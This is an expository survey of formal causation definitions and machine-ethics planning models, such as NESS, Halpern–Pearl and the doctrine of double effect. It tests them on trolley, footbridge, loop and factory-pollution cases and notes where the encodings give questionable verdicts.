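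The links also have no dates, so a later event can count as the cause of an earlier one. Suppose rain floods a cellar on Monday and the water blows a fuse. On Friday, while the cellar is still flooded, a pipe bursts there. The burst pipe has "the cellar is flooded" as an effect, and that fluent led to the blown fuse, so by the third rule Friday's burst pipe counts as having caused Monday's blown fuse.

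### Harm that never happened

Agents can also be responsible for harm they averted, and in that case the run contains no harmful event to trace back. Berreby and colleagues say that one event prevents another if three conditions hold:

- it ends a fluent that the other event needs, or that an earlier event in the chain leading to it needs;
- all the other preconditions of the prevented event hold;
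- the prevented event doesn't occur.

For the first condition, the program uses a separate set of hypothetical links, which it takes from the lists of preconditions and effects regardless of which events occurred. Throwing the switch ends the fluent "the train is on main section 0". Hypothetical links run from that fluent through the train's later positions to the crash into the five people on section 4. Because the five are on section 4 and the crash never occurs, the program derives that throwing the switch prevented it. On the footbridge, the crash that kills the onlooker prevents the crash into the five in the same way.

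This method needs only one run. Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid the alternative, which was to simulate the story with and without the action and compare the answer sets. The second condition covers only the preconditions of the prevented event, not those of the events leading up to it. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the prevented event would otherwise have happened, although Berreby and colleagues say it does. If a gap in the main track would have stopped the train at section 2, the five were never in danger, but all three conditions still hold and the program records that the bystander saved them.

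The solver's trace for the switch, in which the train is briefly on both tracks, has a related problem. The switch was supposed to stop the train from moving along the main track but didn't at time 0. The program still reported that the switch prevented the crash, because the hypothetical links don't depend on what the train did.

### Leaving the action out

Rerunning the model gives the right answer for the track with a gap. If nobody throws the switch, the train stops at the gap and the five live, so throwing it saved nobody. A rerun also shows that the bystander did not cause the man's death in the shooting case, because the man is dead with or without the diversion.

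In law, this is the "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. The shooting also shows the test's weakness. If we leave out the shot and keep the diversion, the trolley kills the man. He dies whichever act we leave out, so by this test neither the gunman nor the bystander caused his death.

Cases like this are overdetermined, and Sarmiento and colleagues argue that they are common outside philosophy, for example in pollution and economic loss. In their example of the village and the two factories, the medicine factory's treatment plant is broken, so either factory's wastewater alone can raise pollution to the threshold at which the village's own treatment plant fails.

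The example has two versions. In one, the speaker factory starts first, and the lake has already reached the threshold by the time the medicine factory starts polluting. Lawyers call this preemptive causation. In the other, the factories start together and their discharges combine, which is duplicative causation. The table shows what happens in the model if the medicine factory starts one step after the speaker factory or at the same time.

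| Production left out | Speakers first | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| None | no water from time 3 | no water from time 3 |
| Speakers | no water from time 4 | no water from time 3 |
| Medicines | no water from time 3 | no water from time 3 |
| Both | water | water |

The but-for test leaves out one production at a time. The village still loses its water each time, so the test finds no cause in either version.

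Including the time in the outcome helps with one of these cases. If the outcome is "the village has no water at time 3", leaving out the speakers changes it when they come first, so the test identifies the speaker factory. Leaving them out makes no difference when both factories start together. The do-no-harm principle can't use the timing in either case because it compares only final states, and the village ends up without water whether it loses it at time 3 or time 4.

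### Whose discharge is it?

The do-no-harm check of Lindner and colleagues tests the plan with each subset of the agent's actions removed, so it can detect some overdetermined harm. Suppose one agent runs both factories and plans to start both. Removing only one of these actions doesn't save the village's water, but removing both does. The harm was avoidable, so the plan is impermissible in both versions.

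Now suppose the agent runs only the speaker factory, and the medicine factory's production is an exogenous event. The reruns leave out only the agent's own actions, so the village loses its water whether or not the agent starts the speaker factory. Starting it is therefore permissible, even when the speakers are made first and their wastewater shuts down the village's plant.

In the original story, a separate automated agent runs each factory. If each agent treats the other's production as an exogenous event, both plans pass the do-no-harm check, and together they leave the village without water. If one agent controls both factories, the same two discharges fail the check.

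The verdict changes because the check tests whether the agent could have avoided the harm by doing less. That is a reasonable test for an agent deciding what to do, since the speaker factory's agent can't save the water by doing less. But it doesn't identify who polluted the lake, and a program that treats "permissible" as "did no harm" will be wrong about who did.

### Necessary to a sufficient set

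The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s in response to the failures of the but-for test. Under the NESS test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to some set of actual, earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The outcome itself could still have happened without that condition.

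In the pollution case, one sufficient set contains the speaker factory's wastewater, and another contains the medicine factory's wastewater and the broken treatment plant. The medicine factory's wastewater is necessary to the second set because the broken treatment plant pollutes nothing by itself. This is true even though the speaker factory's wastewater would have polluted the lake anyway.

In 2022 Sarmiento and colleagues formalised the test for action languages. Their definition works backwards from the outcome:

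1. Find a smallest set of fluents that is enough to make the outcome true. If the outcome can come about in several ways, there may be several such sets.
2. For each fluent in the set, find the event that made it true. The event counts only if the fluent was false just before it and has stayed true since.
3. If the event is exogenous, treat its triggering conditions as a new outcome and go back to step 1. If it is an action, stop there.

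The search also stops at facts that were true from the beginning, which the formalism attributes to events before time 0.

When both factories start at time 0, the program traces the lack of water back to the failure of the village's plant, then to the excess pollution, and then to the discharge at time 1. A discharge occurs if the speaker factory produces wastewater, or if the medicine factory produces wastewater while its treatment plant is broken. Both conditions were true at time 1, so the causes are the start of speaker production, the start of medicine production and the earlier breakdown of the medicine factory's treatment plant.

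The next table gives the run in which the speakers come first.

| Time | What has just become true | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (treatment plant already broken) | speaker factory starts |
| 1 | speaker wastewater | discharge; medicine factory starts |
| 2 | medicine wastewater; pollution too high | discharge again; village plant fails |
| 3 | no water in the village | |

The discharge at time 1 pushes the lake's pollution over the threshold, and only the speaker factory has wastewater then. The medicine factory's wastewater helps trigger the discharge at time 2, but the lake is already over the threshold, so this discharge changes nothing and the causal chain from the medicine factory ends there. Starting the speaker factory is therefore the only action that counts as a cause.

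Requiring an event to change something also gives the right answer for the shooting. The man was already dead when the trolley hit him, so the crash didn't make "the man is dead" true. The comparison of the three methods below applies the 2015 chain rules to a version in which each factory has its own discharge event.

| Case | But-for test | 2015 chain rules | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man shot, then hit by the trolley | neither act | both acts | the shot |
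| Speakers first | neither factory | both factories | speakers |
| Factories together | neither factory | both factories | both factories |

Sarmiento and colleagues make a small mistake in applying their definition to the last case. They list the two starts and the breakdown as one sufficient set, but the definition doesn't allow a set to contain anything superfluous, so there should be two sets. All three are still causes. With this correction, the factories differ in a way that could matter morally. In the model, the decision to make speakers was sufficient without any other cause, while the decision to make medicines also needed the breakdown.

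The formal version also misses some causes. Suppose an emergency tanker will automatically bring water to the village if the village's plant fails, but somebody blocks the road. The program traces the lack of water to the failed plant and then to the factories. It misses the roadblock, which stopped an event that would have ended the harm but didn't make anything in that chain true. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that a correct formal version of NESS should count an event as a cause whenever the outcome would not have happened without it, which is the but-for test. The roadblock passes this test because the village would have had water without it, yet the 2022 definition doesn't count it as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a relation for prevention, which they say an ethical evaluation needs.

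### Billy's accurate miss

The most influential definition of causation in computer science comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It uses structural equations, which calculate each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a variable's usual equation with a chosen value.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the Halpern–Pearl definition with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to start the fire. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the fire would have started without it. The Halpern–Pearl definition lets us change other variables before applying the test. If the arsonist hadn't dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause, and so are both factories when they start together.

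An extension of the definition measures how responsible each cause is. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. The two factories each get 1/2, because we have to remove one of them before the outcome depends on the other. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter gets 1/6.

Without a limit on the changes, too many events would count as causes. In Halpern's version of the bottle story, Suzy and Billy both throw accurately, but Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. If we could simply suppose that Suzy didn't throw, Billy's throw would count as a cause. The definition therefore adds a check in which the variables between the throw and the broken bottle may keep their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, that Billy does, and that his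 rock still doesn't hit. The bottle then stays whole, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

The answer is right, but it depends on a state that the model's equations rule out, in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. The equivalent in the pollution case is the medicine factory discharging untreated wastewater into a clean lake without polluting it. Sarmiento and colleagues object that a causal inquiry should stick to the facts. They quote a 2018 talk in which Halpern said of this step, "I am sort of violating the way the world works." They also argue that choosing which changes to allow resembles a policy choice. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes several revisions of the definition since Pearl's first version in 2000.

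In the talk, Halpern defended the step by saying that it seemed necessary and that the other definitions they had tried didn't work. The 2014 article contains a better reply. The equations describe what happens when nothing outside the model interferes, and an intervention can override any of them. A forest can burn without lightning or a match if a volcano erupts. Similarly, holding fixed that Billy's rock misses could represent something outside the model knocking it off course, which is physically possible.

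Halpern also ranks states by how normal they are, to exclude far-fetched alternatives. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The equations have the same form as those for the forest fire, so under the original definition the antidote is a cause of the person's survival. Since people don't normally poison coffee, the ranking excludes the alternative in which the assassin does, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

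This doesn't answer the objection about Billy, because in the 2014 version the ranking limits only the search for a case where the outcome depends on the cause, and Billy's miss comes up in the other check. The ranking also gives the modeller more control over the result. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking, although psychology and law offer some guidance on what counts as normal.

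The reply about interventions shows that the definition is coherent, but it doesn't make the test purely factual. That may matter less for a moral program than Sarmiento and colleagues suggest. The planning approach of Lindner and colleagues also uses strange alternatives, such as a bystander who pushes a man without moving him. The choice of definition also makes no difference in many examples. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of NESS is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet those conditions.

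### Causes in a history of actions

Structural equations have no built-in way to represent actions or time. In 2007, Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl therefore analyzed causation in the situation calculus, where each situation is a history of actions. Berreby and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using an event-based logic, since structural models can't distinguish a condition from a change, or an action from an omission.

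Batusov and Soutchanski found problems in Hopkins and Pearl's proposal and published a new definition in 2018. The program starts with a history and an effect that was false at the beginning and true at the end. It looks for the last action that changed the effect from false to true. It then works out what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and to have the effect, and looks for the action that made those conditions true. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) explains this backward step, which uses the same rules that predict the results of actions.

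For example, suppose a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it and then picks up another. Dropping the first object broke it, and the robot could drop it only because it had picked it up. Picking up and dropping the first object are therefore both causes of the breakage, but picking up the second object is not.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) applies it to actions with more than one possible result. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) applies it to domains where some quantities change continuously, and calls the action that made the effect true the "primary cause".

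When the speakers come first, the 2018 definition gives the same answer as NESS. In this history, the speaker factory starts and a discharge follows, then the medicine factory starts and another discharge follows. The first discharge pollutes the lake for good, and starting the speaker factory makes that discharge possible. But the definition applies to sequences of single actions, so it can't represent two factories starting together. The modeller would have to put one of them first, and that choice would determine which factory would count as the cause.

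Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate another difference with an electrical circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. A person strapped to electrodes gets a shock if the power is on and at least one of three switches is closed. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At time 0, one person opens it and another closes switch 2. At time 1, other people close switch 3 and turn on the power.

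By the NESS definition, the causes of the shock are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, the 2018 definition would also include the original closing of switch 1, because the power could cause a shock only if some switch was closed, and closing switch 1 first met that condition. Under that definition, closing switch 2 would be a "maintenance cause", which protects something already achieved. They object that switch 1 was open when the current flowed and so contributed nothing.

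Sarmiento and colleagues also answer the possible objection that switch 3 was redundant because switch 2 was already closed. They say this concerns responsibility, not causation. They follow Wright's division of a legal case into three stages: whether the defendant's conduct was of a kind that could bring liability, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second stage is purely factual, and they want their program to handle only that stage.

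But in their definition, the encoding determines whether coming first matters. Suppose the village's plant doesn't fail until evening, long after both factories have polluted the lake. If a single fluent records that the pollution is too high, the first discharge makes it true and the second changes nothing, so only the speaker factory is a cause. If each factory's pollution has its own fluent, as each switch does in the circuit, both factories are causes.

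In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) sought a simpler definition based on leaving actions out. They define the cause as the shortest opening part of the history where the effect holds from the end of that part onwards and does not come about if that part is removed. As in the reruns of plans, the program skips any later action that the removal makes impossible.

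This simpler definition doesn't handle preemption. In the history where the speakers come first, removing the first two actions doesn't prevent the pollution, because the medicine factory would still pollute the lake. Removing the first three does, since the last discharge is impossible without wastewater. Under this definition, the cause therefore consists of starting the speakers, discharging their wastewater and starting the medicines, even though the medicine factory's wastewater arrived too late to matter.

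Liu and Belle discuss a similar result with a robot that breaks one object and then another, and accept that it seems counterintuitive. They prove that a cause under their definition always includes every action in Batusov and Soutchanski's chain, but it can also include others. These extra actions are a serious drawback for assigning blame.

### Causing and enabling

Suppose someone forgets to close a front door, and a burglar walks in and robs the house. Sarmiento and colleagues say that this person enabled the burglary but didn't cause it, because the burglar still had to decide to go in. They think the distinction is especially important in medical ethics, for example in separating euthanasia, where a doctor ends the patient's life, from assisted suicide, where the patient performs the final act.

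Sarmiento and colleagues' action language can distinguish causing an event from enabling it because it separates the event's preconditions from its triggering conditions. The open door is a precondition of the burglary, while the triggering conditions also include the burglar's will to act. Causing an event means bringing about its triggering conditions. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest defining enabling as bringing about an event's preconditions, but leave the details to future work.

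The older definitions don't separate causing an event from making it possible. In the 2015 chain rules, any precondition that holds leads to the event that needs it, so the chain behind a burglary includes the open door and the person who left it open. Batusov and Soutchanski's definition also includes actions that only make a later action possible, such as picking up an object before dropping it. Including them is harmless when one robot performs both actions, but less so when someone else chooses the second.

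Even in the newer language, the result depends on how the modeller divides up the story. If "rob the house" is a single action that requires an open door, the person who left the door open only enabled the robbery. The modeller could instead write "try the door" as the burglar's action and "the burglar gets in" as an exogenous event, triggered when someone tries an open door. The open door is then part of the triggering condition, so the person who left it open becomes a cause of the break-in.

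## How are goals, means and intentions represented?

A definition of causation can establish that pulling the lever led to a man's death. The doctrine of double effect also depends on whether the bystander intended that death, but a planning task doesn't represent intentions separately. Lindner and colleagues instead treat the planner's goal as what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do the same when they sketch how to apply the doctrine to a planner, and write that an explicit goal gives the agent's intention "trivially".

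This is convenient, but a goal lists only the facts the agent wants to be true at the end. Suppose a bystander hates the man on the side track and is glad of the chance to kill him. If the goal is still only that the five are alive, this bystander is modelled in exactly the same way as a well-meaning one. The modeller can add "the man is dead" to the goal, but has to learn about the hatred from a source outside the model.

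Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make a similar point with two self-driving cars that have the same available actions and utility function. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Double effect permits this for the ordinary car but forbids it for the other. A program also can't infer intentions from utilities alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to, because they know it is out of reach.

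*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by how the agent's behaviour would change if an outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the man on the footbridge were going to fall onto the track by himself, the bystander would not need to push him, so getting him onto the track is part of what the bystander intends. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, the bystander would still pull the lever, so his death is a side effect. On this definition, agents intend their means as well as their ends, whereas Lindner and colleagues test means and ends separately.

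### Deleting an effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a simple rule for finding means in a plan. One effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and a later action produces the second. Lindner and colleagues object using the example of the robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Serving Bob requires that Bob wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so the rule counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having it. The rule would also fail to identify the man's death as a means in the footbridge case. In that encoding, no later action requires the man to be dead, and no action produces the survival of the five, because they were alive all along.

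Lindner and colleagues' own definition of a means is a counterfactual test. A fact is a means to a goal fact if the goal fact is true at the end of the plan but would be false if the first fact were deleted from the effects of some of the plan's actions.

The word "some" matters, as two of their examples show. In the first, a plan switches on a lamp and then lights a candle. Each action has the effect "the room is lit", and the goal is for an object in the room to be visible. In the second, a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Each press has the effect "the switch is pressed", which triggers an exogenous event that turns the light on or off and releases the switch. The light is off at first, and the goal is for it to be off at the end.

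| Effect deleted from | Lamp and candle: is the object visible? | Toggle switch: is the light off? |
|---|---|---|
| neither action | yes | yes |
| the first action | yes | no |
| the second action | yes | no |
| both actions | no | yes |

A program that deleted one effect at a time would wrongly find that lighting the room was not a means to seeing the object. Deleting every occurrence at once would produce the same error about the switch. The definition therefore requires trying every combination of effects, as the do-no-harm principle does with actions.

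The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids a plan if a harm in its final state is a means to a goal fact. Because the principle covers only harms that last until the end, it can miss temporary ones. Suppose a robot locks a nurse in a cupboard, takes medicine that she was guarding, and lets her out. She is free in the final state, so the program does not check whether locking her in was a means.

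The usual repair is to add a permanent fact such as "the nurse has been locked in", but this doesn't help here because taking the medicine depends on her being in the cupboard at that moment. If the program deletes only the permanent fact, she is still in the cupboard and the robot still gets the medicine, so the permanent fact isn't a means either. It would be a means only if the modeller made the theft depend on it.

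### The five conditions of double effect

Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect permits a plan that meets all five conditions in this table. The last column covers doing nothing in either trolley case.

| Condition | Pull | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No action in the plan is bad in itself | holds | fails | holds |
| 2. At least one goal fact is good | holds | holds | holds |
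| 3. No goal fact is bad | holds | holds | holds |
| 4. No harm in the final state is a means to a goal fact | holds | fails | holds |
| 5. The final state has a total above zero | holds (4) | holds (4) | fails (−4) |

Pushing fails the first condition because the modeller gave `push` a value of −1. It fails the fourth because the five die if the program deletes the effect of `push`. The encoding combines the man's position and his death in one value, so the test can't distinguish which of them stops the trolley. Changing the value of `push` to 0 would remove only the first objection. The fourth condition would still rule out pushing, in line with the majority judgment, because the encoding connects the man's death to the rescue.

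That condition is also absolute, so the push would fail it even if it saved five hundred people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, traditional Catholic applications also include an absolute prohibition on causing an innocent person's death for the sake of a good end.

If the bystander hates the man and the bystander's goal includes the man's death, pulling the lever is impermissible under the third condition, even though the outcome for the trolley and everyone on the tracks is the same as before.

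Taken literally, the conditions leave the bystander on the footbridge with no permissible option, because doing nothing fails the fifth. The definition calls the final state "the goal state", so Lindner and colleagues may have meant to judge only plans that reach the goal. In that case, refusing to push is neither permitted nor forbidden. If a robot's goal is to fetch a newspaper and the modeller gives that goal a value of 0, the second condition forbids the errand even though it harms nobody. Philosophers apply the doctrine of double effect to acts with both good and bad effects, and a program should probably do the same.

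### Harm that would have happened anyway

Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that passes do-no-harm but fails do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second principle seems more lenient because it forbids harm only as a means. Their example uses abstract variables, which the following story makes concrete.

A robot's goal is for a garden to win a prize. The garden has two hedges of equal height, and losing the right-hand one counts as a harm because birds are nesting in it. The robot's only action is to cut down both hedges. At noon, a judge awards the prize if the hedges are level, and a storm flattens the right-hand hedge whatever the robot has done.

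If the robot doesn't cut, the storm still destroys the right-hand hedge, so the harm was unavoidable and the plan passes the do-no-harm test. To check whether the harm was a means, the program keeps the action but deletes its effect on the right-hand hedge. In that case, the left hedge is down at noon but the right one is still standing, so the garden doesn't win. The loss of the right-hand hedge therefore counts as a means.

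This example is rather artificial, because the garden would also have won if the robot had done nothing. A medical case avoids that problem. Suppose a patient will die at noon whatever anyone does, and another patient needs his heart. The transplant can go ahead only if the first patient is dead before noon, so a doctor gives him a lethal injection at eleven. Do-no-harm permits the injection, because he is dead in the final state with or without it. But if the program deletes his death from the effects of the injection, he lives until noon and the transplant doesn't happen, so do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it. The second verdict is much more plausible. Do-no-harm goes wrong because it compares only final states and does not count the hour of life the patient lost.

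### Means and intention in one rule

Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program covers the conditions on means and intention with one rule, because they equate using a bad event as a means with intending it. One of the rule's four clauses forbids using a bad event to bring about a good one. Another forbids using one bad event to prevent another, which rules out the push.

The remaining two clauses concern actions that prevent a good event as a means to something else. As written, they can never apply, because both require the prevented event to have effects. An event can have effects only if it occurs, and a prevented event never occurs. The program would therefore miss, for example, a case in which someone stops a rescue in order to profit from its failure.

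Merging the conditions also removes any way to represent malice. If the bystander diverts the trolley purely to kill the man on the side track, his death leads to nothing good and prevents nothing bad, so the rule doesn't prohibit the act. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differ once a model represents intentions explicitly.

Their 2017 double-effect rule keeps the merger but drops prevention. One part of the rule checks only whether a bad effect leads to a good one, which is enough for the three experimental treatments. In the trolley stories, the five survive because a crash doesn't happen, so this part would permit the push. The part that weighs good effects against bad ones would reject the push, but it would also reject the switch, because it counts the one death and not the five that the bystander prevents.

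The Kantian rule of Berreby and colleagues forbids affecting people in a way that isn't the action's aim, and the modeller declares the aims. This gives a perverse result in the switch case. If a bystander diverts the trolley to save the five, the act is impermissible because the resulting crash involves the man on the side track and isn't an aim. If the modeller instead declares that the bystander aims to crash the trolley into the man, the same act becomes permissible. Kant's principle concerns whether the agent treats a person as an end, but the rule tests only whether an event is an aim. In 2018, Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen published a different formalisation, which represents the people affected as well as the agent's goals.

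### An operator for intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention explicitly in their deontic cognitive event calculus, which extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, **I**(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t.

These operators need special rules because ordinary logic can lead to contradictions when applied to them. For example, an agent may know that the killer is the owner of the knife without knowing that the killer is Moe, even though Moe is the owner. Ordinary logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it appears, so we could conclude that the agent does know that the killer is Moe.

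An encoding must also limit which intentions follow from others. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) observes that agents don't intend all the side effects they foresee, and argues that a logic of intention shouldn't make agents intend whatever they know to be equivalent to something they intend. Suppose the bystander knows that the trolley will take the side track if and only if the man dies. If the logic had a rule that extended intentions to known equivalents, a bystander who intended to divert the trolley would also intend to kill the man, and double effect would forbid pulling the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list rules that let an agent know and believe whatever follows from its knowledge and beliefs, but they list no such rule for intention.

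Their program derives the bystander's intention from a duty. The agent intends to save the two people on the main track if it knows what situation it is in, ought to save them in that situation, and believes that it ought to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to work out this duty from more basic premises, but they enter it by hand. The intention therefore comes from the modeller, just as a planner's goal does. The program also doesn't detect malice that the modeller hasn't recorded, because it treats the condition "the agent intends no bad effect" as true whenever it can't prove that the agent intends one.

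The derived intention is the same in the switch and footbridge cases, so it can't explain why the verdicts differ. Pushing the man fails only the condition on means. To test that condition, the program removes everything in the model that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm. The two people still survive when the man on the side track is removed, but they die when the man from the bridge is removed, because nothing blocks the trolley.

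Removing a whole person from the model is a less precise test than deleting a single effect. Suppose the bystander asks a signalman to throw the switch, and the diverted trolley then kills the signalman. If the program removes him from the model, nobody throws the switch and the people on the main track die. The program would therefore classify his death as a means to saving them, although only his throwing the switch helped save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt.

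### The loop case

In the loop case, the diverted trolley would come back to the five from the other direction if it didn't hit the man on the side track and stop. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) sets out Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument from this case. The trolley has to hit the man for the five to live, as on the footbridge, so double effect seems to forbid diverting it. But diverting it seems permissible, because it is hard to see why an extra bit of track should matter. Thomson concluded that we should give up the doctrine. *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Otsuka, 2008) reports that most moral philosophers who have expressed a view agree with her that diverting the trolley is permissible, while respondents to an online survey split about evenly.

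Adding one event to Lindner and colleagues' switch encoding is enough to represent the loop:

```
event      return, at time 3
             if tram = l and man = alive, then men becomes dead
```

If the bystander pulls the lever, the man is already dead at time 3, so `return` changes nothing and the five live. The total is 4, as before.

The survival of the five now depends on the man's death, but the 2019 definition of a means doesn't capture this. It involves deleting effects only from the agent's actions, and the man's death is an effect of the event `advance`. The program therefore has nothing to delete, and pulling the lever passes all five conditions. This matches most philosophers' judgment, but only because the program never tests whether the rescue depends on the death.

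The modeller can reverse the verdict by making the man's death a direct effect of `pull`. The case then has the same structure as the footbridge case, and the five die if the man's death is deleted from the model.

Another option is to let the program delete the effects of events. Lindner and colleagues did this in a preliminary definition in their 2018 workshop paper, which covers an effect of "an endogenous or exogenous action". The final definition in that paper mentions only the actions in the plan, and they don't explain the change. Their 2019 paper keeps the narrower wording. The abstract of their 2020 journal article is almost identical to the 2019 one and mentions no new definition, though an abstract might well omit such a small change.

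With events included, the program can delete the man's death from `advance`. The trolley then returns and kills the five, so his death is a means of saving them and pulling the lever is impermissible. In the ordinary switch case, the five still survive after the same deletion, so pulling the lever remains permissible.

But the broader definition would forbid too much. Suppose a patient dies of natural causes and a surgeon uses his heart to save someone else. If the program deletes the death, the transplant can't go ahead, so the death counts as a means and the operation is impermissible. The program could instead delete an event's harmful effect only if the agent could have avoided the harm by leaving out part of the plan. That would cover the man on the loop but not the patient who died naturally.

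Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rules follow causes through events, so they do not need that repair. Throwing the switch leads to the crash that kills the man. This crash stops the trolley before it reaches the five, so under the prevention rule it prevents the second crash. Because one bad event prevents another, the program forbids throwing the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test also forbids it, because the trolley would reach the people on the main track if the man were not there.

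| Version of double effect | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues (2019) | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| The same, with effects of events deleted too | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Berreby and colleagues (2015) | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

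The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to permit diverting the trolley in the loop case. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur. In her example, people give a party to have fun, but wouldn't give it unless they expected grateful guests to help clean up. They rely on the guests' gratitude but don't give the party in order to produce it. If she is right, an agent can depend on an effect without intending it, and Berreby and colleagues were wrong to treat the two as equivalent.

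According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the doctrine of triple effect allows an agent to use harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend the harm. In their system, this would mean dropping the condition on means and keeping the conditions on intention. The action in the loop case would then become permissible, but so would the push, which failed only the condition on means.

Kamm herself divides the danger into two threats. The bystander diverts the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front, but this creates a new threat from behind, which the man's body removes. A planning task can represent her view with the goal "the trolley does not hit the five from the front". Even if the program can delete the effects of events, deleting the man's death leaves that goal satisfied, so his death isn't a means to it. Liao replies that nobody in the bystander's position would have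 such a goal, because being hit from behind is just as lethal. The bystander wants the trolley not to hit the five at all, and with that goal, the man's death is a means again.

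## How do detail, boundaries and time change the verdict?

Whether the man's death is a means depends, in the loop case, on how the modeller words the goal and, in the footbridge case, on how the modeller divides the facts into variables. Lindner and colleagues describe the heavy man with one variable, which is either `onBridge` or `deadOnTrack`, so their model has no state in which he is on the track and alive.

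### One fact or two

This version separates where the man is from whether he is alive:

```
variables  place: bridge or track
           man:   alive or dead
           men:   alive or dead

action     push
             possible only if place = bridge
             place becomes track
             man becomes dead

event      advance, at time 1
             if place = bridge, then men becomes dead

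start      place = bridge, man = alive, men = alive
goal       men = alive

values     man = alive:  1     man = dead: -1
           men = alive:  5     men = dead: -5
           both places:  0
```

The totals are still 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing, but the program can now delete the man's death from the effects of `push` and keep his fall. When it reruns the case without his death, he is alive on the track, the trolley still stops and the five survive, so his death is not a means to saving them. Their survival depends on his position, which has a value of 0 and so isn't a harm. The table shows the double-effect verdict on pushing.

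| Encoding | `push` has a value of −1 | `push` has a value of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One variable for the man (2019) | impermissible: bad act, harm used as a means | impermissible: harm used as a means |
| Two variables | impermissible: bad act | permissible |

The split also makes pushing permissible under do-no-instrumental-harm. The other four principles don't test for means, so their verdicts stay the same.

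A coarser model has the opposite effect on the switch case. Suppose a single variable, `side`, is either `quiet` or `manRunOver`. Pulling the lever changes `side` to `manRunOver`, and the five die at time 1 if `side` is still `quiet`. This is the published footbridge encoding with different names, so the man's death counts as a means and double effect forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and colleagues gave the trolley's position its own variable in the switch case but combined position and death in the footbridge case. Their means test treats the two cases alike if both are modelled at the same level of detail.

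Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program is less sensitive to how the modeller divides the facts, because its rule about means applies to events. A single event, `crash`, both kills the onlooker and stops the train. But a modeller could divide that event into a collision that stops the train and a death that follows from the collision. The death would then prevent nothing, so the program would permit the push.

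### The closeness problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem. Foot raised it with a story about explorers who have dynamite and are trapped in a cave by rising water, with a fat man stuck in the only exit. She imagines them arguing that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces" (reprinted in a worksheet by Women in Parenthesis, 2020). She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where to draw the line.

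Pruss (2020) mentions another standard example, Bennett's bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead. Maitzen (2012) applies the problem to the footbridge, where the bystander could claim to have intended only that the man stop the trolley. The two-variable encoding represents this claim in code. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) describes the objection that intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever has to intend harm.

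One reply is to treat an agent who intends something close enough to a harm as intending the harm itself. A modeller could do this by giving `place = track` a negative value. The man's position would then be both a harm and a means, so double effect would again forbid the push. But it would also forbid sending a signalman onto the track with a red flag, even if the driver saw him and braked in time. There is no agreed test for what is close enough. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

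Other defenders of the doctrine accept a strict notion of intention. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) illustrates their view with someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is a flame-thrower. On this view, that person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, even while knowing that the flames will kill. Someone who accepts this view has no reason to object to the two-variable encoding, but needs another reason to reject the push.

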